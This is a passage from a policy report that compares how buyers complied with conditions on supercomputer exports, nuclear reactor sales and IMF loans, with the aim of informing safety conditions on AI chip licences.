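The computer industry thought the controls did more harm than good. An official of the US Chamber of Commerce called the failed Indian sale "a horror story", and a Cray executive said that Washington had created a competitor for US companies. The Council on Competitiveness, a business group, estimated in 1994 that the remaining controls meant $640 million in lost sales and 12,240 lost jobs. But US makers told GAO auditors that they had lost no sales in tier 3 countries to foreign rivals, according to *Export Controls*, GAO's testimony to Congress on its 1998 report. Both claims could be true, because a company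 loses money on a blocked sale even if no rival gets it, and the auditors asked after the controls had loosened.

Opponents of nuclear proliferation judged the controls by how much delay they caused. Milhollin (1998), who ran a research group opposed to the spread of nuclear weapons, argued in *US Export Controls on Dual-Use Technology* that Argentina and Brazil gave up nuclear weapons partly because export controls had made the programmes expensive. He also saw the Param as a vindication of the controls, because India had been forced to build a machine it could not buy. Other opponents said that four years of delay had slowed India's weapons work, but this is hard to establish. India tested nuclear devices in May 1998, and an Energy Department study that year concluded that personal computers were adequate for the simple designs a new nuclear state could manage.

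Neither argument addresses whether buyers obeyed the safeguard plans they signed. Compliance on paper was nearly automatic, because buyers who needed a licence had to sign a plan to get the computer. The best evidence that a plan made a difference comes from the weather centre in New Delhi, where US security reportedly kept the government's own engineers from using a government computer. There is almost no evidence either way for buyers who ran their machines without Americans present, because by 1998 Commerce had stopped reading the logs that would have shown whether they complied. Nor can anyone tell whether buyers kept to their plans over the years. The plans allowed Commerce to inspect at short notice, but it did not do so.

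These conditions also required less than a safety condition would. They restricted who could use one computer and for what, and a buyer could comply without changing anything else it did. No safeguard plan required a government to pass a law or adopt a policy. The tiers came a little closer to doing that, because officials placed each country partly according to its own export controls and its membership in agreements against the spread of weapons. A government could hope for easier access if it tightened its laws, but Washington did not promise any country a better tier for a particular reform.

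## When did nuclear suppliers' conditions take hold?

Buyers of nuclear reactors have had to promise much more than buyers of US supercomputers, who promised to control one machine. Since the late 1970s, many reactor buyers have had to open all their declared nuclear sites to international inspectors, and the United Arab Emirates has given up uranium enrichment and spent fuel reprocessing in a binding agreement. The earliest promises date from the 1950s, so historians can follow what governments did for decades after they received their reactors.

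### Reactors in return for inspections

Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 percent uranium-235, an isotope that makes up less than 1 percent of natural uranium. The same enrichment machines can raise that share to about 90 percent, which is bomb material. A running reactor also produces plutonium in its fuel, and a country that can extract it chemically, a step called reprocessing, can build a bomb with that instead.

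Selling a reactor therefore gives the buyer some of the skills and materials needed for weapons. Under Atoms for Peace, the United States accepted this risk in exchange for promises of peaceful use. After the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957, buyers increasingly had to accept its safeguards as well. The agency's inspectors count the fuel, seal the stores, install cameras and compare what they find with the operator's records.

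The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, made this exchange a general rule. Countries without nuclear weapons promise never to build them and to accept inspections, and in return they have a right to peaceful nuclear technology. Belfield's and O'Keefe's chip proposals both draw on this bargain.

US officials expected nuclear trade to give them influence. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller 2017) cites a 1957 National Security Council report predicting that the US lead in civilian nuclear technology would make other governments readier to accept safeguards. In the 1960s Washington also kept enriched uranium cheap so that countries would choose reactors that needed imported fuel.

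### From one reactor to the whole country

At first a buyer usually had to accept inspections only of what it had bought, so it could run an inspected American reactor and build an uninspected one next door. The NPT closed that gap for its members, but India, Pakistan, Israel, Brazil, Argentina and South Africa all stayed outside the treaty for many years and could still buy.

The US Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 extended the safeguards required for American exports to plants that the buyer had built itself. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries that first met in 1975, adopted the same rule only in 1992. In the 14 years between, a buyer that disliked the American terms could look for a supplier that asked for less.

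Even then, inspectors mainly checked the material that a country had declared. The Additional Protocol, an extra agreement between a country and the IAEA, addresses that weakness. Governments finalised it in 1997, after Iraq and North Korea had run secret programmes while belonging to the NPT (Davenport, 2026, *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal*). A country that adopts it must report on activities such as uranium mining, nuclear research and making enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit more places, often with 24 hours' notice, and take samples to check for traces of secret work.

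The protocol is voluntary. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Saudi Nuclear Deal Would Set a Dangerous New Proliferation Precedent*, 144 states have signed it. Iran, one of them, stopped applying it in early 2021. The suppliers' group has never required the protocol for ordinary reactor sales, but since 2011 it has asked for it, or a comparable arrangement, before members sell enrichment or reprocessing equipment.

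| Condition | Main dates | What inspectors could check | What a buyer could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise of peaceful use | 1950s | Often nothing | Decide for itself what "peaceful" meant |
| Safeguards on supplied items | From the late 1950s | The imported reactor or fuel | Build an uninspected plant of its own |
| Safeguards on the whole country | NPT from 1970, US exports from 1978, suppliers' group from 1992 | All declared nuclear material | Hide a site |
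| Additional Protocol | From 1997 | More sites, more information, traces of secret work | Refuse to adopt it, or stop applying it |

### India's peaceful explosion

In 1956 Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, and the United States supplied the heavy water the reactor needed to run. India promised both countries it would use these supplies for peaceful purposes. The contracts gave neither supplier a right to inspect the reactor, which started up in 1960. India then built its own plant to separate plutonium from the spent fuel.

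In 1970 US officials warned India that they would regard a nuclear explosion as a breach of the heavy water contract. In 1971 the Canadian prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, gave Indira Gandhi a similar warning, and she declined to discuss how the agreement would apply to something that had not happened. On 18 May 1974 India set off a device containing plutonium from the Canadian reactor and called it a peaceful nuclear explosion.

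India had some basis for calling its nuclear explosion peaceful. The United States had spent years testing nuclear explosives for digging harbours and freeing natural gas, and the NPT has an article on the benefits of peaceful explosions. India could say that it had kept its promise because the contracts had never defined "peaceful". This is as clear a case of nominal compliance as any in the nuclear record, and the suppliers had made it easy by writing a condition that nobody could check.

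Suppliers punished India unevenly. Canada stopped its nuclear cooperation at once. The United States kept selling fuel for the American-built power station at Tarapur until the 1978 act required inspections of all the country's nuclear sites, which India refused. France took over the fuel supply in 1982, and China and Russia later supplied some. When Russia agreed to sell fuel in 2001, 32 of the 34 members of the suppliers' group objected that the sale broke the group's guidelines, but Russia went ahead.

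Meanwhile, India finished one of its Canadian-designed power reactors without Canada and built more on the same pattern, much as it later built the Param when it could not buy a second Cray. Its refusal still hurt its nuclear power program, because it had little uranium of its own. By 2008, a fuel shortage was forcing its reactors to run far below capacity.

### Sweden, South Korea and Taiwan

Sweden planned in the late 1940s to generate nuclear power and make weapons plutonium as a by-product. By the early 1960s its reactor programme relied on American heavy water, and military use would have violated at least the spirit of its agreement with Washington. In 1963 Swedish officials concluded that reactors running on enriched uranium would be cheaper. The United States would supply the fuel, subject to inspections. Miller cites the historian Thomas Jonter, who found that Sweden had become dependent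 on US technology without intending to, and that Washington could use this dependence to dissuade it from making weapons plutonium. Sweden had other reasons to give up its plans for a bomb, including domestic opposition.

South Korea began a secret weapons programme in the early 1970s and ordered a reprocessing plant from France. The United States put pressure on both governments. It threatened to cut off nuclear supplies and signalled to Seoul that the wider alliance was at risk, while Canada threatened to withhold power reactors. South Korea cancelled the French plant in January 1976. Two scholars whom Miller cites, Daniel Drezner and Etel Solingen, think the threat to nuclear supplies was serious in itself, because South Korea was counting on reactors to reduce its energy imports after the 1973 oil crisis.

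Taiwan was in a similar position. It imported more than 80 percent of its energy, and the United States supplied the fuel for its reactors. When Taiwanese officials met in 1977 to discuss American demands about the nuclear programme, most thought Taiwan had to accept them because nuclear plants would soon provide half the island's electricity and Washington controlled the fuel.

Taiwan kept its original promise for about ten years. In the 1980s its scientists secretly returned to reprocessing, and the United States learned of it from Chang Hsien-yi, a senior official at Taiwan's nuclear research institute who had been passing information to the CIA. Chang left for the United States in January 1988, and Washington made Taiwan shut down the research reactor that would have supplied the plutonium. The promise held after that because the United States had an informant inside the programme and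 enough influence to close it a second time.

South Korea did better, though not perfectly. It adopted the Additional Protocol in 2004 and then disclosed that its scientists had separated plutonium in 1982 and enriched uranium in 2000, both in quantities far too small for a weapon. Without the protocol, the government would have had much less reason to report the experiments, and they might still be secret.

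It is hard to say how much of this the nuclear trade explains. Miller accepts that American threats to withdraw military protection and aid were central in both Asian cases. He also treats Japan, Sweden, South Korea and Taiwan as easy tests of the argument because all four were allies or friends of the United States. A threat to stop fuel deliveries might have achieved much less against a country that did not also rely on American troops or weapons.

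### Iraq under inspection

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear research centre, Tuwaitha, where they checked the fuel Iraq had declared and found it in order. After Israel bombed the Osirak reactor there in 1981, Iraq started a secret enrichment programme. Some of the work went on at Tuwaitha, in buildings the inspectors had no reason under their rules to enter.

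Foreign intelligence agencies did not do much better. In 1983 the CIA found no identifiable weapons programme and assumed that Iraq would need a large foreign reactor to get a bomb in the 1990s. Miller judges that by the 1991 Gulf War Iraq was probably only a few years from a basic weapon. Inspectors discovered the enrichment equipment after the war because Iraq's defeat forced it to let them search.

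Iraq had also planned to break the safeguards on its declared fuel. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it began a crash programme to take highly enriched uranium from its research reactor fuel, which the IAEA was monitoring, and make one bomb before the inspectors noticed. The war stopped the work, and Iraq admitted to it only in 1995. On paper, Iraq had been meeting its obligations for most of two decades. The IAEA's reports were accurate about what its inspectors had the right to examine, but that did not include Iraq's undeclared work.

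### India's waiver

Under the suppliers' 1992 rule, India could not buy reactors or fuel from members of the group unless it opened all its nuclear sites to inspection, which it refused to do because some of them made weapons. In September 2008 the group exempted India at the request of the United States. The Bush administration wanted India as a strategic partner and hoped to sell it reactors.

In return, India promised to separate its civilian sites from its military ones and put 14 of its 22 reactors, counting those under construction, under permanent IAEA safeguards. It also agreed to an Additional Protocol, though a much narrower one than most countries accept, and repeated its voluntary halt to nuclear tests. It kept these promises, and countries such as Kazakhstan and Canada later sold it uranium.

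The conditions worked in that India did what it had agreed to do. But the other eight reactors stayed outside inspection, and imported fuel for the civilian plants left India free to use more of its own scarce uranium for weapons. For 16 years the suppliers had wanted inspections of the whole country, and they settled for part of it. India got these terms by holding out until a large supplier cared more about good relations with India than about its compliance.

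Exceptions like this may weaken compliance by other countries. Kaplow (2014) used data on violations of the nuclear non-proliferation regime to test a theory of why compliance with the same rules varies over time. The theory is that each country cares whether others are complying and judges this from the regime's past record. The data supported the theory, so further violations are more likely in a regime that has tolerated them.

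### The UAE's promise

A country that wants US reactors must first have a "123 agreement", named after the section of the US Atomic Energy Act that lists nine non-proliferation criteria for such deals. In its 2009 agreement, the UAE went further than the law requires by promising not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel on its territory and by accepting the Additional Protocol. American officials and members of Congress came to call these two commitments the "gold standard".

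The UAE has kept to the conditions. It has four large power reactors at Barakah, the last of which began commercial operation in 2024, and it imports all their fuel. A South Korean company built them, but the design contained American technology, so the sale needed Washington's consent. The United States could therefore impose its terms even though no American company sold the reactors, much as it now does with chips made in Taiwan.

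Few others accepted the gold standard. Vietnam obtained an agreement without it in 2014, and Congress did not try to block the deal. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Washington was stricter in the Middle East, insisting that Jordan and Saudi Arabia legally renounce both technologies, and talks with both stalled.

The UAE may also ask to revise its agreement if the United States gives a neighbour better terms (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). The Emirati promise was therefore likely to last only as long as Washington held the rest of the region to the same condition.

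### The Saudi agreement in December 2026

The United States has now offered better terms to a neighbour, Saudi Arabia. The two countries signed a 123 agreement in July 2026, and the Trump administration sent it to Congress on 24 August. The agreement does not require Saudi Arabia to adopt the Additional Protocol, and it could allow the kingdom to enrich uranium up to 20 percent, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026). Two side letters on carrying out the agreement remain secret.

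The two governments will study for two years whether enrichment in Saudi Arabia makes commercial sense. If it does, one option is a plant that Americans build and run, so that Saudi Arabia does not acquire the technology. Davenport notes that the United States has never supplied enrichment technology under such an agreement. If the study finds that enrichment does not make commercial sense, Saudi Arabia can reportedly pursue it alone or with another country after ten years. Saudi Arabia could therefore get enrichment after either result, so the study delays enrichment but puts few conditions on it.

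Washington negotiated its own inspection arrangement in place of the protocol. According to AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), it would cover only sites where the two countries cooperate, not nuclear facilities that Saudi Arabia builds with someone else. This reopens part of the gap that the 1978 act was meant to close. Saudi Arabia must still accept ordinary IAEA safeguards on all its declared material, but these are the same safeguards that Iraq accepted.

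Congress had tried to prevent this. A law passed for the 2020 budget year restricts the president from submitting an agreement with a country that has not adopted the protocol, unless the president first sends Congress a report. The administration sent one in November 2025, which was all the law required to drop the condition.

In October, Senators Jeff Merkley and Ed Markey introduced a resolution to block the Saudi nuclear agreement, which gave the Senate a chance to vote on the agreement before it takes effect. On 1 December they expected a vote within days, but The Express Tribune's *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact* (2026) reported that the resolution was unlikely to pass both chambers. AGSI expects the agreement to enter into force later in December. Democrats take control of Congress in January and could still make the agreement harder to carry out.

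Trump also insists that the deal depends on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognised Israel, although the deal's text contains no such requirement. The Saudi government has avoided disputing his claim in public. If Washington does enforce one condition on the Saudis, it may be this one rather than inspections.

Saudi Arabia had more choice of suppliers than Taiwan had in 1977. By July 2024 it had reportedly approved state-linked companies from China, France, South Korea and Russia as bidders for its first reactors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Prospects for U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Energy Cooperation*. The administration argues that the deal will benefit American industry and workers, and the U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) describes a partnership worth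 billions of dollars over several decades. If Washington had insisted on the gold standard, it might have lost both the contract and its influence over the programme. But it has shown the next buyer that holding out can win looser terms. Carnegie Endowment notes that Washington has also opened the door to enrichment and reprocessing for South Korea, half a century after making Seoul cancel its French plant.

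### What the statistical studies found

Political scientists have tried to measure whether civilian nuclear trade spreads weapons or restrains them. None of their studies directly tests any individual condition, but together they help explain when a supplier has leverage over a buyer.

Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) reached a more worrying conclusion from data on more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries with more agreements were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed in building weapons, especially if they also faced military threats. On this evidence, the promises in the agreements did not fully offset the risk from the skills that came with them.

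Miller's 2017 article looked at reactors instead of agreements. More than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data had signed nuclear power agreements without ever starting to build a power reactor, so they had received some help but had no power stations to lose. For each year from 1954 to 2000, Miller recorded whether each country had a power reactor and whether it started a weapons programme the following year.

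| Country's situation | Country-years | Yearly chance of starting a weapons programme |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor operating | 592 | 0.17% |
| No reactor operating | 5,606 | 0.25% |
| Reactor operating or under construction | 780 | 0.51% |
| Neither | 5,418 | 0.20% |

The last two rows give only weak support to the fear that reactors lead to bombs. The 0.51 percent of 780 is only four countries, and one of them is Iran, whose reactor project was dormant when its weapons programme began. Richer, more industrial countries are also more likely to have both reactors and the means to build weapons. Miller ran nine statistical models, most with controls for such differences, and found no statistically significant effect in any of them. In seven of the nine, countries with reactors were slightly less likely to seek weapons.

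Such small numbers can't rule out a moderate effect in either direction. In one model that allowed for wealth and industry, countries with reactors had 40 percent higher odds of starting a weapons programme, though the estimate was very uncertain. Industrial capacity raised the odds about sevenfold in the same model.

Miller gives two reasons why reactors do not lead to more weapons, both relevant to conditions. The first is that a country that buys reactors is easier to watch. In 60 declassified US intelligence assessments of 15 countries that were seeking weapons, analysts underestimated the programme in 14.8 percent of cases where the country had a reactor built or under construction, and in 51.5 percent of cases where it did not. They were not much more accurate overall, however, because they overestimated the programme in nearly half of the cases with reactors. The sample may also be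 skewed, since governments choose what to declassify.

A country with reactors also has more to lose. Among countries seeking weapons, those with reactors faced US sanctions in 29 percent of the years, compared with 8.9 percent for those without. Reactors last for decades and need new fuel regularly, and only 12 countries made fuel rods for the most common type when Miller was writing. In Japan, the nuclear industry has become a restraint on pursuing weapons. After North Korea's 2006 nuclear test, Japanese industry officials opposed even discussing a bomb, partly because the discussion could have disrupted their plans for reprocessing.

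The two studies may therefore both be right. Assistance with training and research gives a country skills that it can't hand back, and an agreement does little to stop it from using them. A power station gives its owner a reason to satisfy the supplier for as long as it needs fuel. This would explain why India could ignore its promise about a research reactor, while Taiwan could not ignore a threat to half its future electricity.

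### Sanctions that nobody saw

An earlier article, *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller 2014), examined why American sanctions seemed to fail so often. It combined a statistical analysis of countries from 1950 to 2000 with a new list of US non-proliferation sanctions and histories of the South Korean and Taiwanese programmes. Since the late 1970s, when Congress wrote the threat of sanctions into law, sanctions have rarely stopped a weapons programme already under way. But they seem to have deterred governments from starting one, and the more a country depended on the United States for trade and security, the less likely it was to try.

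The successes are hard to see because a country deterred from starting a programme never faces sanctions. Governments that start one anyway tend to be isolated and have little to lose, like North Korea's, so sanctions fall mainly on the countries where they work worst. Nicholas Miller of Brown University counts nearly a dozen countries that started weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple that have done so since.

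Several reviewers in H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable 11 9* found the book-length version of Miller's case for sanctions convincing. The timing still complicates it, because between 1970 and 2000 most of the world also joined the NPT, the Cold War ended, and some of the governments that had wanted bombs, such as Argentina's and Brazil's military regimes, fell. The link with dependence on the United States is better evidence than the falling total, since the end of the Cold War does not obviously explain why dependent countries in particular held back.

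### Competing suppliers

Nuclear suppliers compete, so a buyer can use one against another. Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, argues that conditions depend on whether the great powers can prevent this competition. When one power dominates, it can organise the other suppliers into a cartel that refuses dangerous sales. When several powers are rivals, each fears losing the customer to the others. With two superpowers, the outcome depends largely on how intense their rivalry is.

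Gheorghe's later book, *Market of Doom*, divides the history into a competitive market up to 1974, a regulated one until 1990 and a tightly controlled one until 2014. India, China and Israel got what they needed during the first period. Brazil and Iraq came later, when suppliers were coordinating their refusals. Gheorghe warns that competitive conditions are returning, and the list of Saudi bidders suggests the same.

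Early (2020) notes in *Article Review 136* that this is an explanation at the level of the whole international system. It explains why India faced softer terms in 1956 than South Korea did in 1975, but not why the UAE accepted the gold standard in 2009 while Saudi Arabia, a prospective buyer in the same market, refused it for years.

In the 1970s, Washington could also sometimes reduce competition among nuclear suppliers. It objected when suppliers planned to sell enrichment or reprocessing technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan, and Miller found that in every case it either stopped the sale, at least in part, or got stricter safeguards. France gave up the plants it would have supplied to South Korea and Pakistan. The pressure worked on both sellers and buyers, mainly because the sellers were American allies.

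### Willing countries sign first

Miller lists 28 countries, including Belgium, Finland and Mexico, that had nuclear power programmes and never pursued weapons between 1945 and 2009. Nearly all accepted inspections, but most had no plan to build a bomb, and the inspections mainly confirmed what they would have done anyway. Counting these countries as successes would overstate how well the conditions worked.

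The UAE's case raises the same doubt. In April 2008, before it signed anything with Washington, it published a nuclear policy that renounced enrichment and reprocessing, because it wanted to get reactors quickly and reassure its neighbours and suppliers. The agreement made that policy a legal duty, which a later government would find harder to reverse, but it did not lead the UAE to give up anything it was then trying to get. Jordan and Saudi Arabia, which did want to keep the option to enrich, declined to sign similar agreements.

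Suppliers have also tended to press hardest on countries that could not realistically refuse, and to relax the rules for those that could, such as India in 2008. In a simple comparison, strict agreements would then appear to work better than lenient ones, even if the strictness had made no difference.

Miller's hidden successes create the opposite error. If the threat of losing supplies stops governments from ever starting, a record of confrontations will make conditions look weaker than they are. Nobody can say how far the two errors cancel out. The most useful cases are therefore the governments that had begun to acquire a forbidden technology before the supplier objected. There are too few of these for statistics, but their outcomes differed.

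| Case | Condition | Other suppliers | Inspection rights | Dependence on the US for security | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India, 1974 | Peaceful use | France and others later, plus its own industry | None at the reactor | Low | Nominal |
| South Korea, 1976 | No reprocessing | France, until it gave way | IAEA safeguards on all declared material | High | Carried out, with small breaches that it disclosed in 2004 |
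| Taiwan, 1977 | No reprocessing | Few | IAEA safeguards and US access | High | Broken in the 1980s, then enforced |
| Iraq, 1980s | No weapons, safeguards on everything declared | Many sellers of parts | Declared material only | Low | Nominal |
| India, 2008 | Safeguards on civilian sites | Several | 14 of 22 reactors | Low | Carried out, but left the weapons programme alone |
| UAE, 2009 | No enrichment or reprocessing | South Korea, with US consent | Additional Protocol | High | Carried out so far, by a willing country |

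Security dependence fits the results best. South Korea and Taiwan stopped because they feared losing an ally as well as a fuel supply, and India and Iraq had no such ally to lose. Competing suppliers mattered because they determined how much a country would lose by refusing the conditions. France's fuel let India keep Tarapur running for years without accepting full inspections, whereas South Korea had no alternative supplier once France and Canada sided with Washington.

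Inspection rights did less than one might expect. Inspectors under the older rules missed Iraq's programme, and it took an informant to expose Taiwan's. But inspection rights mattered for lasting compliance, since a supplier can't threaten a buyer over a breach it doesn't know about. The South Korean disclosures of 2004 are the best evidence that the stronger inspections uncover small breaches. However, governments can refuse the protocol that allows these inspections, as Saudi Arabia has, or stop applying it, as Iran did, so a government that means to hide a weapons programme can avoid them.

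Pakistan shows that an ally's dependence is not enough to make conditions take hold if the supplier also needs the ally. The United States cut off aid in 1979 because Pakistan was secretly building an enrichment plant. That December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Washington needed Pakistan to help arm the Afghan resistance. By 1981 Congress had waived the sanctions and the Reagan administration was offering $3.2 billion in aid. Pakistan took the money, kept enriching uranium, and could build a bomb by the end of the decade.

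## How often did governments carry out the conditions of IMF loans?

Nuclear suppliers imposed conditions on too few countries for firm statistics. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments that are running out of foreign currency, has kept records of the results of its loan conditions. The loan programmes it approved between 1995 and 2004 contained 7,139 conditions on economic reform alone. The IMF also pays in instalments, so it has money to withhold until the last payment. BIS could similarly license the Malaysian order 250 chips at a time.

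### How a loan programme works

A government that wants a loan negotiates a programme of policies with IMF staff. The IMF's Executive Board, which represents the member governments, approves the programme and then reviews progress before it releases each further instalment. Some conditions are numerical targets, such as a ceiling on foreign debt. Others, called structural conditions, require the government to change laws or institutions or to sell state companies. What happens after a missed condition depends on its type:

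| Type of condition | Example | If the government misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Prior action | Ghana had to finish selling a cement company before its 1999 loan | The Board does not approve the loan or complete the review |
| Numerical performance criterion | A ceiling on new foreign debt | Payment stops unless the Board grants a waiver |
| Structural performance criterion, since abolished | Ghana had to appoint an adviser for the sale of its electricity company | Payment stops unless the Board grants a waiver |
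| Structural benchmark | Pakistan had to put its telephone company up for sale | No waiver needed, and the Board considers the failure in its review |

A government can miss a condition and still receive the loan money. According to the IMF, its Board may waive a missed target if it believes the programme will still succeed, for example because the government narrowly missed the target or is correcting the problem. Staff can also move a missed condition to a later review. At its fourth review of a loan to Madagascar, the IMF required the government to finish taking bids for the state cotton company. The government missed that condition but completed the bidding as a prior action for the fifth review.

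Waivers sometimes make sense, because a drought or a fall in export prices can make a target unrealistic. IMF staff defended them on these grounds in *The Modalities of Conditionality* (2002), but also reported that waivers were becoming more common for structural conditions and not for numerical ones. Shocks would be more likely to put numerical targets out of reach. In 2005 the IMF found that the waiver rate for structural criteria had not fallen, although governments had become better at carrying out the measures after the waiver.

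The IMF later abolished structural performance criteria. A government can now miss any structural condition except a prior action without needing a waiver.

Pakistan's current loan shows how much the IMF's Board can overlook in a review. According to Dawn's *The lender that governs* (2026), the programme contained 75 structural conditions in May 2026. That month the Board called Pakistan's implementation "exceptional" while criticising a shortfall in tax revenue, officials told Rana (*IMF board calls performance 'exceptional'*, 2026).

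### Half the conditions on time

The most detailed count is in the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Structural Conditionality in IMF-Supported Programs* (2007). Governments met 54 percent of structural conditions on time, compared with more than 80 percent of numerical economic targets.

The 54 percent excludes prior actions, because governments had taken nearly all of them by definition. Including them would raise the rate to about two thirds. The figure also excludes programmes that had collapsed, and including those would lower the rate to less than half. Governments met about half of the missed conditions late or in part.

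The evaluators also graded conditions from 43 programmes by how much each would change if a government carried it out. Drafting a plan or sending a bill to parliament got the lowest grade. One-off steps, such as an audit, got the middle grade, and lasting changes, such as passing a law or privatising a company, got the highest. Fewer than 5 percent of the conditions received the highest grade, and 43 percent received the lowest. A government could therefore have met most of its conditions without changing much.

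| Structural conditions, without prior actions | Number | Met on time |
|---|---|---|
| Little or no effect by themselves | 409 | 53% |
| Limited or temporary effect | 453 | 56% |
| Lasting effect | 44 | 32% |
| In the IMF's main fields, such as tax, public spending and banking | 625 | 58% |
| In other fields, such as privatisation and social policy | 281 | 43% |

The 32 percent figure is rough because it rests on only 44 conditions. More surprisingly, governments missed nearly half of the conditions that required little more than a document. They also met performance criteria about as often as benchmarks, even though only a missed performance criterion could automatically stop a payment.

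The evaluators then found that reform continued after the programme in about 55 percent of the policy areas that the conditions covered, stalled in almost 40 percent, and went backwards in just over 5 percent. On these figures, governments were far more likely to stop reforming than to undo reforms. Critics of the IMF had argued that governments often undid reforms after receiving the money.

Governments were almost equally likely to reform further whether they had met the condition on time, met it late or never met it. Meeting a condition on time was therefore a poor sign of what a government would do next. The test was crude, because it counted any later reform in the same field, even one unconnected with the condition, and it cannot prove that the conditions achieved nothing.

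IMF staff found in 2002 that, after allowing for each country's past record, requiring more prior actions (measures a government must take before it is paid) made no significant difference to a programme's later success. BIS would have similar trouble judging from a buyer's conduct before the chips arrive whether it is committed to the safety conditions or just wants the chips quickly.

In a 2018 update, the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office found that compliance had improved modestly, but it was still concerned that governments did not regard the reforms as their own. The IMF's *2018 Review of Program Design and Conditionality* (2019) examined programmes running between September 2011 and the end of 2017. In 2024, the IMF drew on the review's lessons in guidance telling staff to improve the focus, depth and implementation of structural conditions, which suggests that the old weaknesses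 remained.

The IMF's next review of programme design and conditionality covers 132 programmes approved between 2018 and 2024 (IMF, *2026 Review of Program Design and Conditionality*, 2025). A public consultation on it closed in May 2026 with 83 responses (IMF, 2026). In July, Bretton Woods Project's *New Independent Evaluation Office report calls for stronger integration of climate* (2026) listed the review as due by the end of the year.

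### Borrowers with powerful friends

The IMF usually stops payments automatically when a government misses a performance criterion. *The Political Economy of IMF Lending in Africa* (Stone 2004) cites a finding by Fund researchers that this or another failure to comply interrupted 70 percent of programmes in the 1990s. The Board then has more discretion over whether to resume lending and whether to relax the conditions first.

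Stone used monthly data on 53 African countries from 1990 to 2000 to measure how long each suspension lasted. The statistical model allowed for economic policy and for domestic politics, such as coming elections and the risk that a government would fall. Ties to the IMF's most powerful members still made a large difference:

- The countries that received the most US aid waited less than 6 months on average, while those that received the least waited almost 24.
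- Membership of the CFA franc zone, a currency area backed by France, shortened the wait by almost 17 months.
- Membership of the Commonwealth, which links Britain with many former colonies, shortened it by about a year, though the true effect could be anything from two weeks to two years.

Falling currency reserves helped to predict when the IMF suspended a programme, but none of the measures of compliance with the IMF's targets helped to predict how long the suspension lasted. Stone concluded that the IMF suspended programmes for technical reasons and resumed them for political ones.

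The well-connected countries recovered faster, but they also had their programmes suspended more often. Stone argues that they broke their conditions more readily because they expected a lighter punishment. The faster recoveries might instead reflect better government, since Commonwealth members, for instance, are expected to follow recommended economic policies. But better government would not easily explain the more frequent suspensions.

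Stone found that the IMF was more lenient with the countries its main funders cared about most. This counts against another theory, that the IMF is lenient because lending justifies its budget. If that were the reason, it should be strictest with those countries, since the funders would be watching.

The IMF suspended Pakistan's access to loans after the country tested nuclear weapons, and restored it in 2001 when Pakistan agreed to help the United States against the Taliban. Stone points out that neither decision was related to Pakistan's economic management, which remained poor. Boston University's recent *Toward More Effective IMF Programs* finds that countries aligned with the IMF's Western shareholders are more likely to get less stringent conditions in the first place.

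Washington's influence at the IMF is indirect, since it has to persuade other members. With chip licences, the US government both controls access and is the powerful ally that might want a condition waived. The UAE's exemption from licensing in July 2026, which BIS justified mainly by military cooperation and investment, suggests how easily a safety condition could be waived for similar reasons.

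### Domestic politics and excessive demands

Having powerful allies explains why the IMF is lenient with some governments, but not why governments miss so many conditions. In *What Determines the Implementation of IMF-Supported Programs?*, Mourmouras, Ivanova and colleagues (2003) looked for the reasons within the borrowing countries. They measured whether programmes broke down, whether governments met the conditions, and how much of the promised money the IMF paid.

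Domestic politics mattered most. Programmes did worse in countries with strong special interests, unstable or divided governments, inefficient bureaucracies, or deep ethnic and linguistic divisions. The IMF's effort and the number and type of conditions it set made no material difference.

Other researchers put more of the blame on the conditions. Of the 668 programmes that the IMF approved between 1980 and 2009, compliance problems interrupted 371, and 241 of those never resumed. *Compliance, defiance, and the dependency trap* (Reinsberg, Stubbs and Kentikelenis, 2021), a study of 763 programmes from 1980 to 2015, found that programmes requiring more structural reforms to free up markets were more likely to break down. Investors then lost confidence and charged the government more to borrow, which could send it back to the IMF for another loan with more conditions.

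In The Conversation's *Lots of IMF programmes are never completed because they're unworkable*, Reinsberg and Stubbs blame IMF departments for adding the reforms they cared about without enough thought for local circumstances. In the Philippines in 1994, the IMF pushed for changes to oil pricing and tax policy that each needed approval from Congress. Some IMF staff thought this was more than the political system could handle.

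These findings conflict, and the evaluation office's results may partly explain why. Compliance fell as programmes covered more policy areas, but did not fall as the number of conditions rose. Romania had 46 conditions for each year of its programme, and its officials told the evaluators that neither the number nor the detail was a problem. In their reply to the evaluation, IMF staff called the number of conditions "at best a crude metric" (IMF 2007).

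The IMF negotiates mainly with finance ministries and central banks. They can track dozens of conditions about their own work but have trouble getting other ministries to carry out reforms. Similarly, a trade ministry that wanted chips could promise that AI developers would report safety incidents, but another agency would have to collect and investigate the reports.

### The dispute over ownership

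The IMF calls a government's commitment to the reforms in its programme "ownership". Critics argue that a condition is unnecessary if the government already wants the reform and unlikely to work if it does not.

The evaluation office's 13 country studies mostly support the critics. Armenia, Colombia, Pakistan and Romania, where the governments were most committed, made the most progress. The Dominican Republic and Laos, where officials had little interest in the reforms, made the least. Kenya's programme, which the evaluators described as rather artificial and pushed from outside, was never completed.

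Governments are rarely united. A finance minister may want the IMF to insist on an unpopular measure, because opponents would then have to reject the loan to block the reform. The evaluators agreed that a country's economic team could sometimes use a condition this way to advance a reform, but found that the reform lasted only if the bodies that had to carry it out also supported it.

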